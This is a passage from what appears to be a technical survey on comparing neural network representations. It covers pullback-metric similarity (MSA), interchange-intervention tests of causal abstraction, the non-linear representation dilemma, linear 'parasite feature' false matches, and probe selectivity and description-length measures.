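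This invariance covers changes of input coordinates, which apply to both networks at once. It does not extend to diffeomorphisms of one network's hidden space. Such a diffeomorphism h changes only that network's metric, to JᵀHᵀHJ, where H is the Jacobian of h. For example, Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino lift the plane of a system with two state variables onto a bowl, sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, −α²x₁² − α²x₂²). The flat and lifted systems are topologically conjugate, but the generalised eigenvalues between their metrics are 1 and 1 + 4α⁴r² at distance r from the centre. For α = r = 1 the spectral ratio is 1 − 1/√5, or 0.55, so MSA detects the difference.

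MSA does ignore one large family of stretches. If a network multiplies all lengths at a point by the same factor, every λ there changes by the same factor, so the ratio λ_min/λ_max stays the same. The factor may differ from point to point. For example, a Mercator map enlarges Greenland many times relative to Africa, but at each point it enlarges all directions equally, so the spectral ratio between a globe and the map is 0 everywhere (apart from the poles, which the map leaves out). MSA therefore compares only angles along the surface, although the pullback metric also records lengths.

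Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino call the spectral ratio a pseudo-distance because it can be 0 for two different matrices. In an appendix, they treat metrics that differ only by a positive factor at each point as equivalent, and MSA then measures the distance between classes of equivalent metrics. Two networks can therefore have an MSA distance of 0 and still differ in intrinsic geometry.

MSA cannot tell encodings apart when the input manifold is one-dimensional, because G is then a single positive number, so there is only one generalised eigenvalue and the spectral ratio is always 0. The circle, the ellipse, the bent loop and the trefoil knot from earlier sections all have MSA distance 0 from one another. They also have distance 0 from a non-injective encoding that sends the angle θ to (cos 3θ, sin 3θ), which merges every angle with two others.

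With two or more input dimensions, MSA can fail to match injective encodings, as the bowl shows. The adding networks give another example if the two angles θₐ and θᵦ vary continuously.

| Shape | Pullback metric | MSA distance from the torus |
|---|---|---|
| Torus | Identity matrix | 0 |
| Disc | Diagonal entries 1, off-diagonal entries cos(θₐ − θᵦ) | 0.56 |
| Clock circle | All entries 1 | 1 |

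For the disc, the eigenvalues are 1 + cos(θₐ − θᵦ) and 1 − cos(θₐ − θᵦ), and averaging over all angles gives a similarity of (2 ln 2)/π, about 0.44. The Clock circle is at the greatest possible distance because it merges neighbouring inputs. Raising θₐ slightly and lowering θᵦ by the same amount doesn't move its vector. The disc merges (a, b) with (b, a), but these generally lie far apart, and merging them doesn't by itself affect G. MSA separates the disc from the torus because the disc changes the angles between steps.

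### Small ripples and a comparison with CKA

Procrustes distance can also be small when the MSA distance is large. Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino add fine ripples to a flat square so that no point moves by more than √2 ε. As ε shrinks, the Procrustes distance goes to 0, but the ripples become steeper in one direction and the MSA distance goes to 1. With ε = 0.01, every point is within about 0.014 of its original position. Anything that reads the activations with slightly more noise than that couldn't tell the flat square from the rippled one.

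They also prove that estimation errors in MSA stay small if the errors in the estimated Jacobian are small relative to its entries, and if neither network's metric is too close to collapsing a direction. Estimating each activation vector accurately is not enough, because the estimate can still have the wrong slope.

CKA also has a local version, which replaces dot products with a Gaussian kernel, so a pair of inputs has a high similarity only if their vectors are close. This version is closely related to topological RSA. Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino show that, as the kernel narrows and the inputs become dense, the score depends on the two networks only through the determinant of the average of their metrics, which measures area and ignores direction. They compare a flat sheet with two others, one stretched in one direction and squeezed in the other, with metric diag(c, 1/c), and one enlarged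 evenly, with metric diag(c, c). For c = 4, this CKA is 0.8 in both cases, while the MSA distance is 0.75 for the first and 0 for the second.

### What MSA found in trained networks

In their main test, Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino trained networks with 500 tanh units to classify the points of a square by their angle around the centre. They set the scale of the starting weights to either 0.1 or 10. Small starting weights put a network in the rich regime, where it learns structured features, while large ones put it in the lazy regime, where it stays close to its random starting representation.

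By Procrustes, a rich and a lazy network were nearly identical, but by MSA they were much less similar than two networks trained in the same regime from different seeds. They differed mostly along the class boundaries. Before training, the rich network's metric was close to a multiple of the identity, because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs. Training then stretched the representation near the boundaries and pushed points towards the class centres. The lazy network kept its random geometry, so after training it resembled its own untrained version more than it resembled a lazy network from another seed.

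They next varied the regime, the number of classes (two or five) and the seed. RSA and CCA gave intermediate similarities to pairs that had little in common, such as a trained and an untrained network, while MSA gave them zero. MSA still ranked the comparisons in this experiment in the same order as Procrustes, RSA and CKA with a Gaussian kernel (rank correlation 1 in each case), and in a somewhat different order from CCA (0.74). MSA spread the scores further apart, which makes a single score easier to judge, but it didn't reveal an ordering that the extrinsic measures had missed.

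The recurrent experiment is better evidence that MSA adds information. It compared an ordinary recurrent network with 100 units to a two-block state-space model, a recurrent design with structured weights. Both had to remember two angles, presented one after the other, and reproduce them after a delay. Time served as a third coordinate alongside the two angles, so G was a 3 × 3 matrix that described how the state changed over time as well as how it depended on the inputs.

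MSA grouped models of the same architecture across seeds and separated trained models from untrained ones. Under RSA, the trained recurrent network was as similar to an untrained state-space model as to a trained one. DSA, which compares dynamics, distinguished the models less well than RSA. MSA's rankings correlated at 0.8 with those of both RSA and DSA, while RSA's and DSA's rankings correlated at only 0.4 with each other. These correlations come from comparing one trained network with a few other models, so they would change noticeably if two models swapped places in a ranking. MSA also showed that the recurrent network's geometry stayed much the same throughout the delay, whereas the state-space model's kept changing.

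The third experiment used Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images from text by gradually removing noise. Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino blended the embeddings of four prompts to form a two-dimensional sheet of prompts. Each point on the sheet gives a probability distribution over generated images, and the Fisher information measures how fast that distribution changes with the prompt. They compared six levels of guidance, a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. Guidance changed the geometry from that of the unguided model, but beyond a certain level of guidance the geometry became more like the unguided one again, especially near the end of generation.

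They suggest that the level with the greatest difference from the unguided model could help choose the setting. The experiment doesn't measure image quality at each level, so this remains a hypothesis.

### How networks warp their inputs

Training can change the geometry of a continuous, injective encoding of a compact input set, but not its topology. The pullback metric shows where the geometry changes.

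In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) trained a network with three hidden units to assign each half of a circle to a different class. After training, small changes in angle near the two class boundaries moved the activations much further than the same changes elsewhere. An untrained network did not show this effect. MSA would give these two networks a distance of 0 because a circle has one dimension, so here the metric itself shows a difference that the score misses.

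For recurrent networks, they proved that if the input signals form an m-dimensional manifold, the states lie on a manifold of at most m + 1 dimensions, with time as the extra dimension. They then trained a network on two noisy signals and a cue indicating which signal matters. Early in a trial, the metric was about equally large for both signals. Near the decision, it had shrunk towards zero for time and for the irrelevant signal, so the manifold was close to a single line.

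In a network that had to remember two angles, the states during the delay formed a torus. The torus kept its shape until the network had to answer, and the network then compressed the angle it was not currently reporting. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that with more angles to remember, the torus needs one dimension per angle.

Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained networks on pairs of angles, which together form a torus. Each angle represented a 0 or a 1, depending on which half of the circle it fell in, and the networks learned to compute a logical function of the two bits, such as XOR. The first hidden layer stretched the torus near the boundaries between halves and compressed it elsewhere, which turned each angle into something close to a single bit. The output layer then stretched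 the torus only at boundaries where the answer changed. Networks with one or two hidden layers reached similar accuracy on XOR, but the one-layer network combined both steps in a single, more complicated geometry.

Rich and lazy networks also differed in behaviour here. When trained without part of the torus, the rich networks still gave correct answers on that part, but the lazy ones did not. The rich representation had high curvature at the class centres, in a regular pattern, while the lazy one was mostly flat with small random bumps. Curvature here is intrinsic, so rolling a sheet doesn't create it. Adding noise to the angles during training reduced the stretching and the curvature, and made the networks' outputs less certain near the boundaries.

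The link between geometry and behaviour holds for small networks and artificial inputs, and none of these experiments changed the geometry directly. Pellegrino and Chadwick also note that networks with different connections can produce exactly the same metric, so a match in geometry does not show that two networks compute the same way.

### Where the metric breaks down

Computing G requires inputs that vary smoothly, but a language model's prompts do not. The diffusion experiment avoided this problem by blending prompt embeddings, but most of the blends don't correspond to any actual text. For brain recordings, researchers would first have to fit a model of the input manifold, which requires dense samples, while Procrustes and CCA work with sparse ones.

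G also loses its inverse when the network collapses a direction. In a recurrent network that starts every trial from the same state, the state at time zero doesn't depend on the input at all, so G is zero in every input direction. Brandon and colleagues derive the metric that a linear network learns for the logical AND of two angles. Apart from a remnant of the starting weights, it is a multiple of

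[cos²θ₁, cos θ₁ cos θ₂; cos θ₁ cos θ₂, cos²θ₂],

with the two rows separated by a semicolon. The determinant of this matrix is 0 at every input, so the trained network has one collapsed direction everywhere. Against any network without a collapsed direction, its MSA similarity is close to 0.

The comparison becomes unreliable if both networks almost collapse the same direction. Suppose a step of length 1 in that direction moves one representation by 0.01 and the other by 0.001, while perpendicular steps keep length 1 in both. The generalised eigenvalues are 100 and 1, and the spectral ratio is 0.9, which is close to its maximum. The score is high only because 0.01 and 0.001 differ by a factor of ten, and in a rich network these small leftover lengths come from the random starting weights.

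### A choice of distance in activation space

The pullback metric uses the ordinary dot product between activation vectors, but the function a network computes doesn't determine which dot product to use. Suppose one layer's activations form a flat sheet and we double one of its coordinates. If the next layer halves the corresponding weights, the network computes the same function, but the MSA distance between the two versions is 0.5. Like linear CKA, MSA is therefore not invariant to invertible linear maps. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same objection to Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

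*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) argues that activation space has no canonical metric, and that pulling one back from another space still requires choosing a metric there. One natural source is the network's output. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) takes J as the Jacobian from a layer's features to a later output, so directions that don't affect that output have length zero and the doubled coordinate makes no difference.

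This solution has a drawback for comparing representations. If we pull the output's metric all the way back to the inputs, the chain rule gives the same G for every hidden layer, since all the layers belong to one function from input to output. The result therefore describes the network's behaviour rather than the particular layer. Many directions in the layer also have length zero, so *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* adds a small constant ε to the length of every direction, which brings back some dependence on the layer's own coordinates.

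Other work uses lengths along the manifold, which MSA discards. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) matches different models through geodesic distances and tests the match by connecting parts of separate models and retrieving corresponding items. The method assumes that the models have learned approximately the same manifold. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) instead estimates a metric from the local spread of the data, and presents it as one possible model of the geometry.

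Distances along the manifold can fit a model's behaviour better than straight-line distances. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as which month comes four months after January. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then fitted another curve through the model's average output probabilities. The table shows how well distances between answers in the activations correlate with distances along the output curve.

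| Answers | Along the activation curve | Straight through activation space |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations for letters and ages are less surprising than they look, because distance along any curve that passes through the letters in alphabetical order grows with the number of letters in between. If two such curves have fairly even spacing, distances along them will correlate almost perfectly, however else the curves differ. The low values in the last column are more informative, because they show that straight-line distance does not capture an order that appears in the model's outputs.

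## Does testing the match by intervention rule out trivial matches?

The measures in the earlier sections compare the vectors that networks produce for their inputs, and most ignore what the later layers do with those vectors. An intervention test takes the later layers into account by changing the activations in one layer, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes as it should.

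Causal abstraction is the theory behind these tests. It describes both a neural network and a proposed algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. The network's variables are its units' activations, and the algorithm's are meaningful quantities, such as whether two shapes are the same. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the corresponding changes to the network's activations.

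### Swapping a variable between two inputs

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is a row of four objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. Circle, circle, star, star gives yes, and circle, square, star, star gives no. An obvious algorithm computes two variables, "the first pair match" and "the second pair match", and checks whether they are equal.

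An interchange intervention tests one of these variables on two inputs, a base and a source. For example, the base could be circle, circle, star, star and the source circle, square, star, star. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but sets "the first pair match" to its value for the source, which is no. The second pair still match, so the answer changes from yes to no. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by replacing the activations that supposedly hold this variable in the base run with those from the source run, then running the later layers. The swap succeeds if the network's answer also changes to no. *PLOT* (2026) defines interchange-intervention accuracy as the share of base–source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap.

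Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a hand-built network whose variables are easy to find. It takes four numbers as input, and the first two units of its first layer compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both units are 0 exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they encode whether the first pair match. Copying their values from a run on another input therefore replaces the value of that variable.

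Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units. Researchers therefore fit an alignment map φ, an invertible map that translates a layer's activation vector h into two blocks, φ(h) = (u, v), where u should hold the variable and v everything else. The swapped vector is

φ⁻¹(u from the source, v from the base),

and the later layers continue from there. The most common method, distributed alignment search, limits φ to rotations. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it as rotating both vectors, swapping the block and rotating back. Gradient descent adjusts φ until the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. In the hierarchical equality task, the inventors of the method found no set of units that matched the algorithm's variables, but a rotation did.

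This test might rule out trivial matches. An invertible map between two injective encodings only has to handle vectors that some input produces. A swap usually creates a vector that no input produces, and the network's later layers can turn that vector into a wrong output.

### Any algorithm and any network that solves the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the hope fails if φ can be any invertible map. Their theorem applies to every algorithm and every network that meet five conditions:

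1. **The inputs are countable.** One can list all possible inputs one after another. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs made of arbitrary real numbers.
2. **Each layer is injective.** For transformers, the proof discussed earlier makes collisions between prompts almost impossible.
3. **Every output is reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some activation vector makes the network prefer that answer strictly, without a tie. A language model can violate this in theory because it has far more possible next tokens than units in its last layer, but such violations seem rare in practice.
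4. **The network has enough room.** It must be deep and wide enough to give every variable of the algorithm its own unit, in an order that respects which variable depends on which, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. **The network solves the task.** Without any swap, it gives the right answer to every input.

Under these conditions, some choice of φ for each layer gives an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

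The XOR problem shows how the proof works. Number the inputs 1 = (0,0), 2 = (0,1), 3 = (1,0) and 4 = (1,1), and take a network that solves XOR and has an injective layer of two units. The proposed algorithm stores the first bit in a variable V and then computes V XOR the second bit. Let φ send the activation vector of input k to the point (k, k). The first coordinate encodes V, which is 0 when the coordinate is 1 or 2 and 1 when it is 3 or 4. The second, spare coordinate also identifies the input.

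Swapping V from source 4 into base 1 gives the point (4, 1). No input produces this point, so φ⁻¹ is not yet defined there. The algorithm takes V = 1 from the source and the second bit, 0, from the base, and outputs 1. We can therefore pick any unused activation vector from which the later layers output 1, and define φ⁻¹(4, 1) to be that vector. There are twelve such mixed points, of which six need a vector that leads to output 1 and six need one that leads to 0. There are always enough unused vectors because the later layers are continuous, so if one vector leads strictly to a given output, every vector close enough to it does too.

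Another algorithm for the same network stores the second bit in V and computes the first bit XOR V. It requires a different output at eight of the twelve mixed points, such as (2, 1), where the first algorithm gives 0 and this one gives 1. Choosing new vectors for those eight points makes φ match the second algorithm perfectly. The network's weights and ordinary activations are the same in both cases.

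For algorithms with variables in several layers, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer. Because the layers are injective, the vector after a swap still encodes the values of all earlier variables. They describe the resulting map as a form of extreme overfitting, since choosing it requires perfect information about the activations and the network's later layers.

The theorem extends the earlier triviality result from inputs to interventions. In that result, the map itself did the computation that separates two encodings. Likewise, φ does the algorithm's computation by sending each mixed point to a vector that already leads to the algorithm's answer.

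Requiring φ to be smooth doesn't rule out trivial matches when there are finitely many inputs. In the XOR example, φ has to send sixteen distinct activation vectors, four natural and twelve mixed, to sixteen distinct points. By Michor and Vizman's theorem, a diffeomorphism of the plane can do this, and the same holds for the n² points that n inputs and one swapped variable produce.

Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) raised an older version of this problem in philosophy. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, nearly every physical object implements nearly every computation. Chalmers replied that in a real implementation, parts of the system must map to parts of the computation, and the system must be one that would respond correctly to changes that never occur. Interchange interventions require both. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the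 theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, and think it probably also applies to the causal accounts philosophers proposed in response.

### Fitted maps for trained and untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that φ exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested both points using identity maps, orthogonal maps and reversible networks. Identity maps leave the activations unchanged, so each variable must have its own units. Reversible networks are nonlinear. Each layer adds a function of one half of the vector to the other half, so subtracting that function undoes the layer.

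Their main experiment used the hierarchical equality task, with each object represented by four random numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units each and solved more than 99% of ordinary inputs. They compared three algorithms: one with two equality variables, one with only "the first pair match", and one that stores a copy of the whole first object and then computes the answer in a single step. For each algorithm, they trained φ on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

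Identity maps generally gave the lowest accuracy. With orthogonal maps, the two algorithms based on equality did well in the early layers and clearly worse in the third, matching the original results for distributed alignment search. With reversible networks as the maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the pattern that seemed to show where the network keeps its variables disappeared.

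With the most complex map, the untrained network scored over 80% in its first layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The network doesn't solve the task, so it doesn't meet the theorem's fifth condition. It can still score well without getting any ordinary input right, because the accuracy counts only runs with a swap, and in those runs φ⁻¹ determines which vectors the later layers receive. As training progressed, simpler and simpler maps reached high accuracy.

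The algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues looked for the cause in their reversible network, since the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. They found no two identical activation vectors among 1.28 million inputs, in ten repetitions, so the network did not seem to merge inputs. When trained on the full training set, the map didn't exceed 55% even on its training swaps. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it exceeded 99% on them, which suggests that it could memorize a small set of swaps but not a large one.

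The distances between vectors help explain why. In the third layer, the closest pair of inputs that agreed on both equality variables was about 0.0003 apart, and the closest pair that disagreed was 0.015 apart, 45 times as far. In the raw inputs the ratio was less than two. The network had nearly merged inputs that the task did not require it to distinguish, and φ has to recover the exact first object from the tiny differences that remain. The test rejected an implausible algorithm here only because this particular reversible network was too weak to fit the map that the theorem guarantees.

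### Networks with a known algorithm

In these experiments nobody knew for certain which algorithm the network used. Sutter and colleagues removed this uncertainty in another task, which has six objects and the rule

(1 = 2 and 3 = 4) or (3 = 4 and 5 = 6).

One algorithm computes the two bracketed conditions and combines them with "or". The other uses the distributive law to compute "3 = 4" and "1 = 2 or 5 = 6", then combines them with "and". Both always give the same answer, so only interventions can tell them apart. The researchers trained one network to hold the variables of the bracket algorithm in particular units of its second layer, and another to hold those of the distributive algorithm.

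| Algorithm trained into the network | Algorithm tested | Accuracy with identity or orthogonal maps | Accuracy with reversible networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Brackets | Perfect | Near-perfect |
| Brackets | Distributive | About 75% | Near-perfect |
| Distributive | Distributive | Perfect | Perfect |
| Distributive | Brackets | About 65% | Perfect |

With orthogonal maps, the test identifies the right algorithm in both networks, but with reversible networks as maps, it accepts both algorithms. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the results on untrained networks, because the test gives a near-perfect score to an algorithm that the researchers did not put into the network.

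The wrong match also held on new inputs, so the fitted map was not just a lookup table. This is probably because the layer still contains enough information for a reversible network to compute the wrong algorithm's variables. The reversible network's inverse can then turn a changed variable into activations that give the right answer. In that case, the map itself performs the algorithm that the test attributes to the network being studied.

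### Juana, Kristi and the mango

The same team also tested language models from the Pythia suite, which has published checkpoints from throughout training. The task was indirect object identification. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Swapping in the value from a sentence whose giver was named first should change the answer to "Kristi".

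Of the four model sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. With reversible networks, the algorithm matched all four, and the match was perfect before training. For the two smallest models, it was worse after training, possibly because training had squeezed their activations into fewer directions.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network reached near-perfect accuracy at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached it only later in training. Orthogonal maps roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to a perfect match only at the end.

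One would expect that last pattern if the model gradually learned the algorithm and stored its variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues say that it makes them lean towards the linear view, but that they cannot justify this formally. An orthogonal map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task.

They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude, which no linear map separates. But once researchers allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Geiger and colleagues replied that nobody had yet found a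 causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, which makes the restriction less of a problem in practice than in theory.

### Does the map work on new data?

One way to answer the theorem is to test the maps on new inputs, where an overfitted map should fail. The maps in the main experiments did not fail, since all the accuracies above come from swaps they had not trained on. But in the language-model tests, the new sentences could contain names from the training sentences.

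Sutter and colleagues repeated the test, training the maps on one set of names and evaluating them on an entirely different set. For the untrained 410-million-parameter model, they could no longer find a map that worked, however complex. For the trained model, reversible networks still gave a perfect match and orthogonal maps a reasonably good one. The untrained model's earlier perfect score therefore depended on evaluating the map with names it had been trained on.

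This is the best evidence that an intervention test with nonlinear maps can still be informative, because a map that worked for any name distinguished the model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. But the team tried only one algorithm in this task, so the result doesn't show that testing on new names would expose a wrong algorithm in a trained model. In the six-object task, the wrong algorithm passed on new inputs, although those came from the same distribution as the training data. A harder test would also change the kind of input.

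The evidence for the theorem also varies between training runs. Of five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds, one never learned the task. Another learned it, but the team found no good map for it, which they attribute to poor tuning of the map's training. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that there is no match, and even a good match doesn't prove that the network uses the algorithm.

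### What defenders of causal abstraction reply

Geiger, Harding and Icard, two of whom helped develop causal abstraction for neural networks, accept the theorem. They define implementation relative to a class of allowed maps, and they are willing to call a match under any class an implementation in a minimal sense. They think the theorem's proof can also be read as a method of control, because it describes how to change any suitable network's activations so that the network behaves as a chosen algorithm would.

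They deny that every implementation explains something. Their example is a circuit that computes two variables for the hierarchical equality task. D₁ records whether the first pair match, and D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The circuit outputs D₂ and never uses D₁. An invertible map nevertheless turns the circuit into the algorithm with two equality variables. The map keeps D₁ and replaces D₂ with "D₁ and D₂ are equal", which is always equivalent to "the second pair match".

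To set "the first pair match" to no in this translated circuit, a researcher has to both set D₁ to 0 and replace the rule for D₂ with one that gives yes only if the second pair differ. Changing D₁ alone has no effect on the output. The circuit passes the test because the map converts a change to one variable of the algorithm into a rewiring of the circuit.

Geiger and colleagues distinguish meaningful matches from trivial ones by whether they predict behavior in new cases. If a child really uses the two-equality algorithm for shapes and faces, and can also tell up from down, the child should be able to solve the task with arrows. A match through an arbitrary map gives no reason to expect this, because the mapped variables may have nothing to do with how the system handles new inputs. Geiger and colleagues therefore want to allow only maps that pick out representations the system uses, and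 they expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

They name three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The last condition is a problem for perfect matches. If a network answers one input incorrectly, an algorithm with the same mistake built in matches it exactly, and then nothing in the network counts as an error. To say that the network misrepresents that input, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the mistake, which matches slightly less well, and accuracy alone can't justify that preference.

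This reply concedes the main point, because it keeps the intervention test as a minimum requirement and leaves the choice of maps to considerations outside the test. The paper also overstates one result, saying that Sutter's team found the maps strikingly hard to learn even with multi-layered reversible networks. That was true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. For the other algorithms in that task, and for most of the language models, the reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps.

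*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under intervention doesn't reveal where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can usually connect the same network and algorithm.

### Linear maps can pass for the wrong reason

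The 2025 paper claimed that the problem does not arise if researchers restrict the maps to linear functions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), which shares several authors with the 2025 paper, qualifies this claim. It shows that an invertible linear map can also produce a false match by joining two unrelated directions in activation space.

They begin with a false grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). No competent language model follows this rule. But a model may have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can link the two, so that swapping gender between two sentences moves the activations along the verb direction and changes the verb, although the model never uses gender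 to choose it. They call such a combination a parasite feature.

Their theorem covers invertible linear maps. It requires a direction that separates the inputs into two classes, a direction that steers the output, and classes compact enough that swaps within a class don't accidentally change the output. The two directions can be orthogonal and concern unrelated concepts. A second theorem reaches the same conclusion for rotations under stricter conditions.

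Two-digit addition gives a small example of the effect. In 27 + 64 = 91, the 9 includes a carried 1, so if we swap in "no carry" from another sum, the answer should fall to 81. Suppose one coordinate of a layer, c, is 1 when there is a carry and −1 otherwise, but no later layer uses it, and the network gets the carry from other units. Another coordinate, s, is 0 for all ordinary inputs, but the network's answer rises by 10 if s exceeds 1 and falls by 10 if s is below −1.

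Let φ(c, s) = (c, s − c), and suppose we replace the first entry of the base's φ with the source's. If the base has a carry and the source doesn't, φ gives (1, −1) for the base and (−1, 1) for the source. The swapped point is (−1, −1), which φ⁻¹ maps to c = −1 and s = −2, so the answer falls by 10, as the algorithm requires. If only the source has a carry, s becomes 2 and the answer rises by 10. If both have a carry or neither does, the swap changes nothing. The accuracy is perfect, even though the network doesn't use c to add.

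A rotation cannot do this here, because swapping the component along a direction at angle θ to the c axis changes s by at most sin 2θ, which never exceeds 1. The linear map succeeds because it can also amplify the change.

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in two models, using a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this map made the false gender rule work under intervention much better than a rotation did. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also found a carry variable that rotations had failed to find in an earlier benchmark. They then moved test prompts to points across the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. In both cases, the two classes of prompts were separated along one diagonal, in a region where the output didn't change, and the output changed along the other diagonal. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model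 does learn, each class already lay in the region that produces its output, and the same direction could both separate the classes and change the output.

They also removed the two-dimensional plane from the addition model. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. The plane can control the answer, but the model hardly needs it to add. The team notes that this evidence is strong but not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

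Researchers disagree about when such a match is false. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in which one of the two directions has no effect on the output, and they treated a match as false if it used such a direction. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* instead treats a match as false when the two directions are causally unrelated. This criterion is clear for gender and verb number, but less so for the carry. The benchmark had listed the carry as a plausible variable, so a researcher could easily have taken the high accuracy as a discovery when a slightly more flexible map found the carry where rotations had failed.

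## Which restrictions make a nonlinear match informative?

A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation produced the doubtful carry match, so researchers who allow nonlinear maps need restrictions that rule out uninformative matches but keep real ones. They can limit the map's complexity or how far it stretches distances, or require it to make accurate predictions on new inputs or to work inside the second network. They can also work out which differences leave a model's outputs unchanged.

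### Accuracy against complexity

The example with eight angles shows why a single limit on complexity isn't enough. The table gives the share of another encoding's variance that is explained by the best polynomial of each degree in the circle's two coordinates. The last row is the average over random choices of points.

| Second encoding | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
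| Ellipse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bent loop | 0.89 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle with each input at three times its angle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight random points | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1 |

The tripled circle becomes a perfect match at degree 3 because cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ and sin 3θ = 3sin θ − 4sin³θ. At degree 4 everything matches, since polynomials of that degree can take any values at eight points on a circle. The random points score higher than the tripled circle at degree 2 but lower at degree 3, so the whole curve of scores against degree is more informative than the score at any one degree. The random points gain 0.29 with each degree until they reach 1, while each of the other encodings reaches 1 at the degree of the formula that generates it.

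Researchers faced the same problem earlier with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of a fixed network. A flexible probe can learn the property instead of reading it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network can't encode these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. The table shows their results for ELMo, an early language model.

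| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4).

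Description length combines accuracy and complexity in one measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) counts the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations. In its online code, the sender transmits a small first block at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on. A probe that needs many examples compresses the early blocks badly, so its total code is longer. For ELMo's first layer, the real tags took about 96,000 bits and the random tags 515,000, compared with 5.2 million without any learning. The probe's accuracies were much closer, at 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones. The description lengths also changed little across ten probe sizes, while the accuracies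 were less stable.

The same calculation could apply to a map between two networks, with the second network's vectors in place of the labels. But the result would still depend on the researcher's choices. One version of the method sends the probe's weights explicitly, and the number of bits each weight takes depends on a prior, a distribution agreed in advance that gives some weights shorter codes than others. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that one can always pick a prior that favours a particular probe. The online code has no explicit prior, but its length depends on the probe's design and training procedure.

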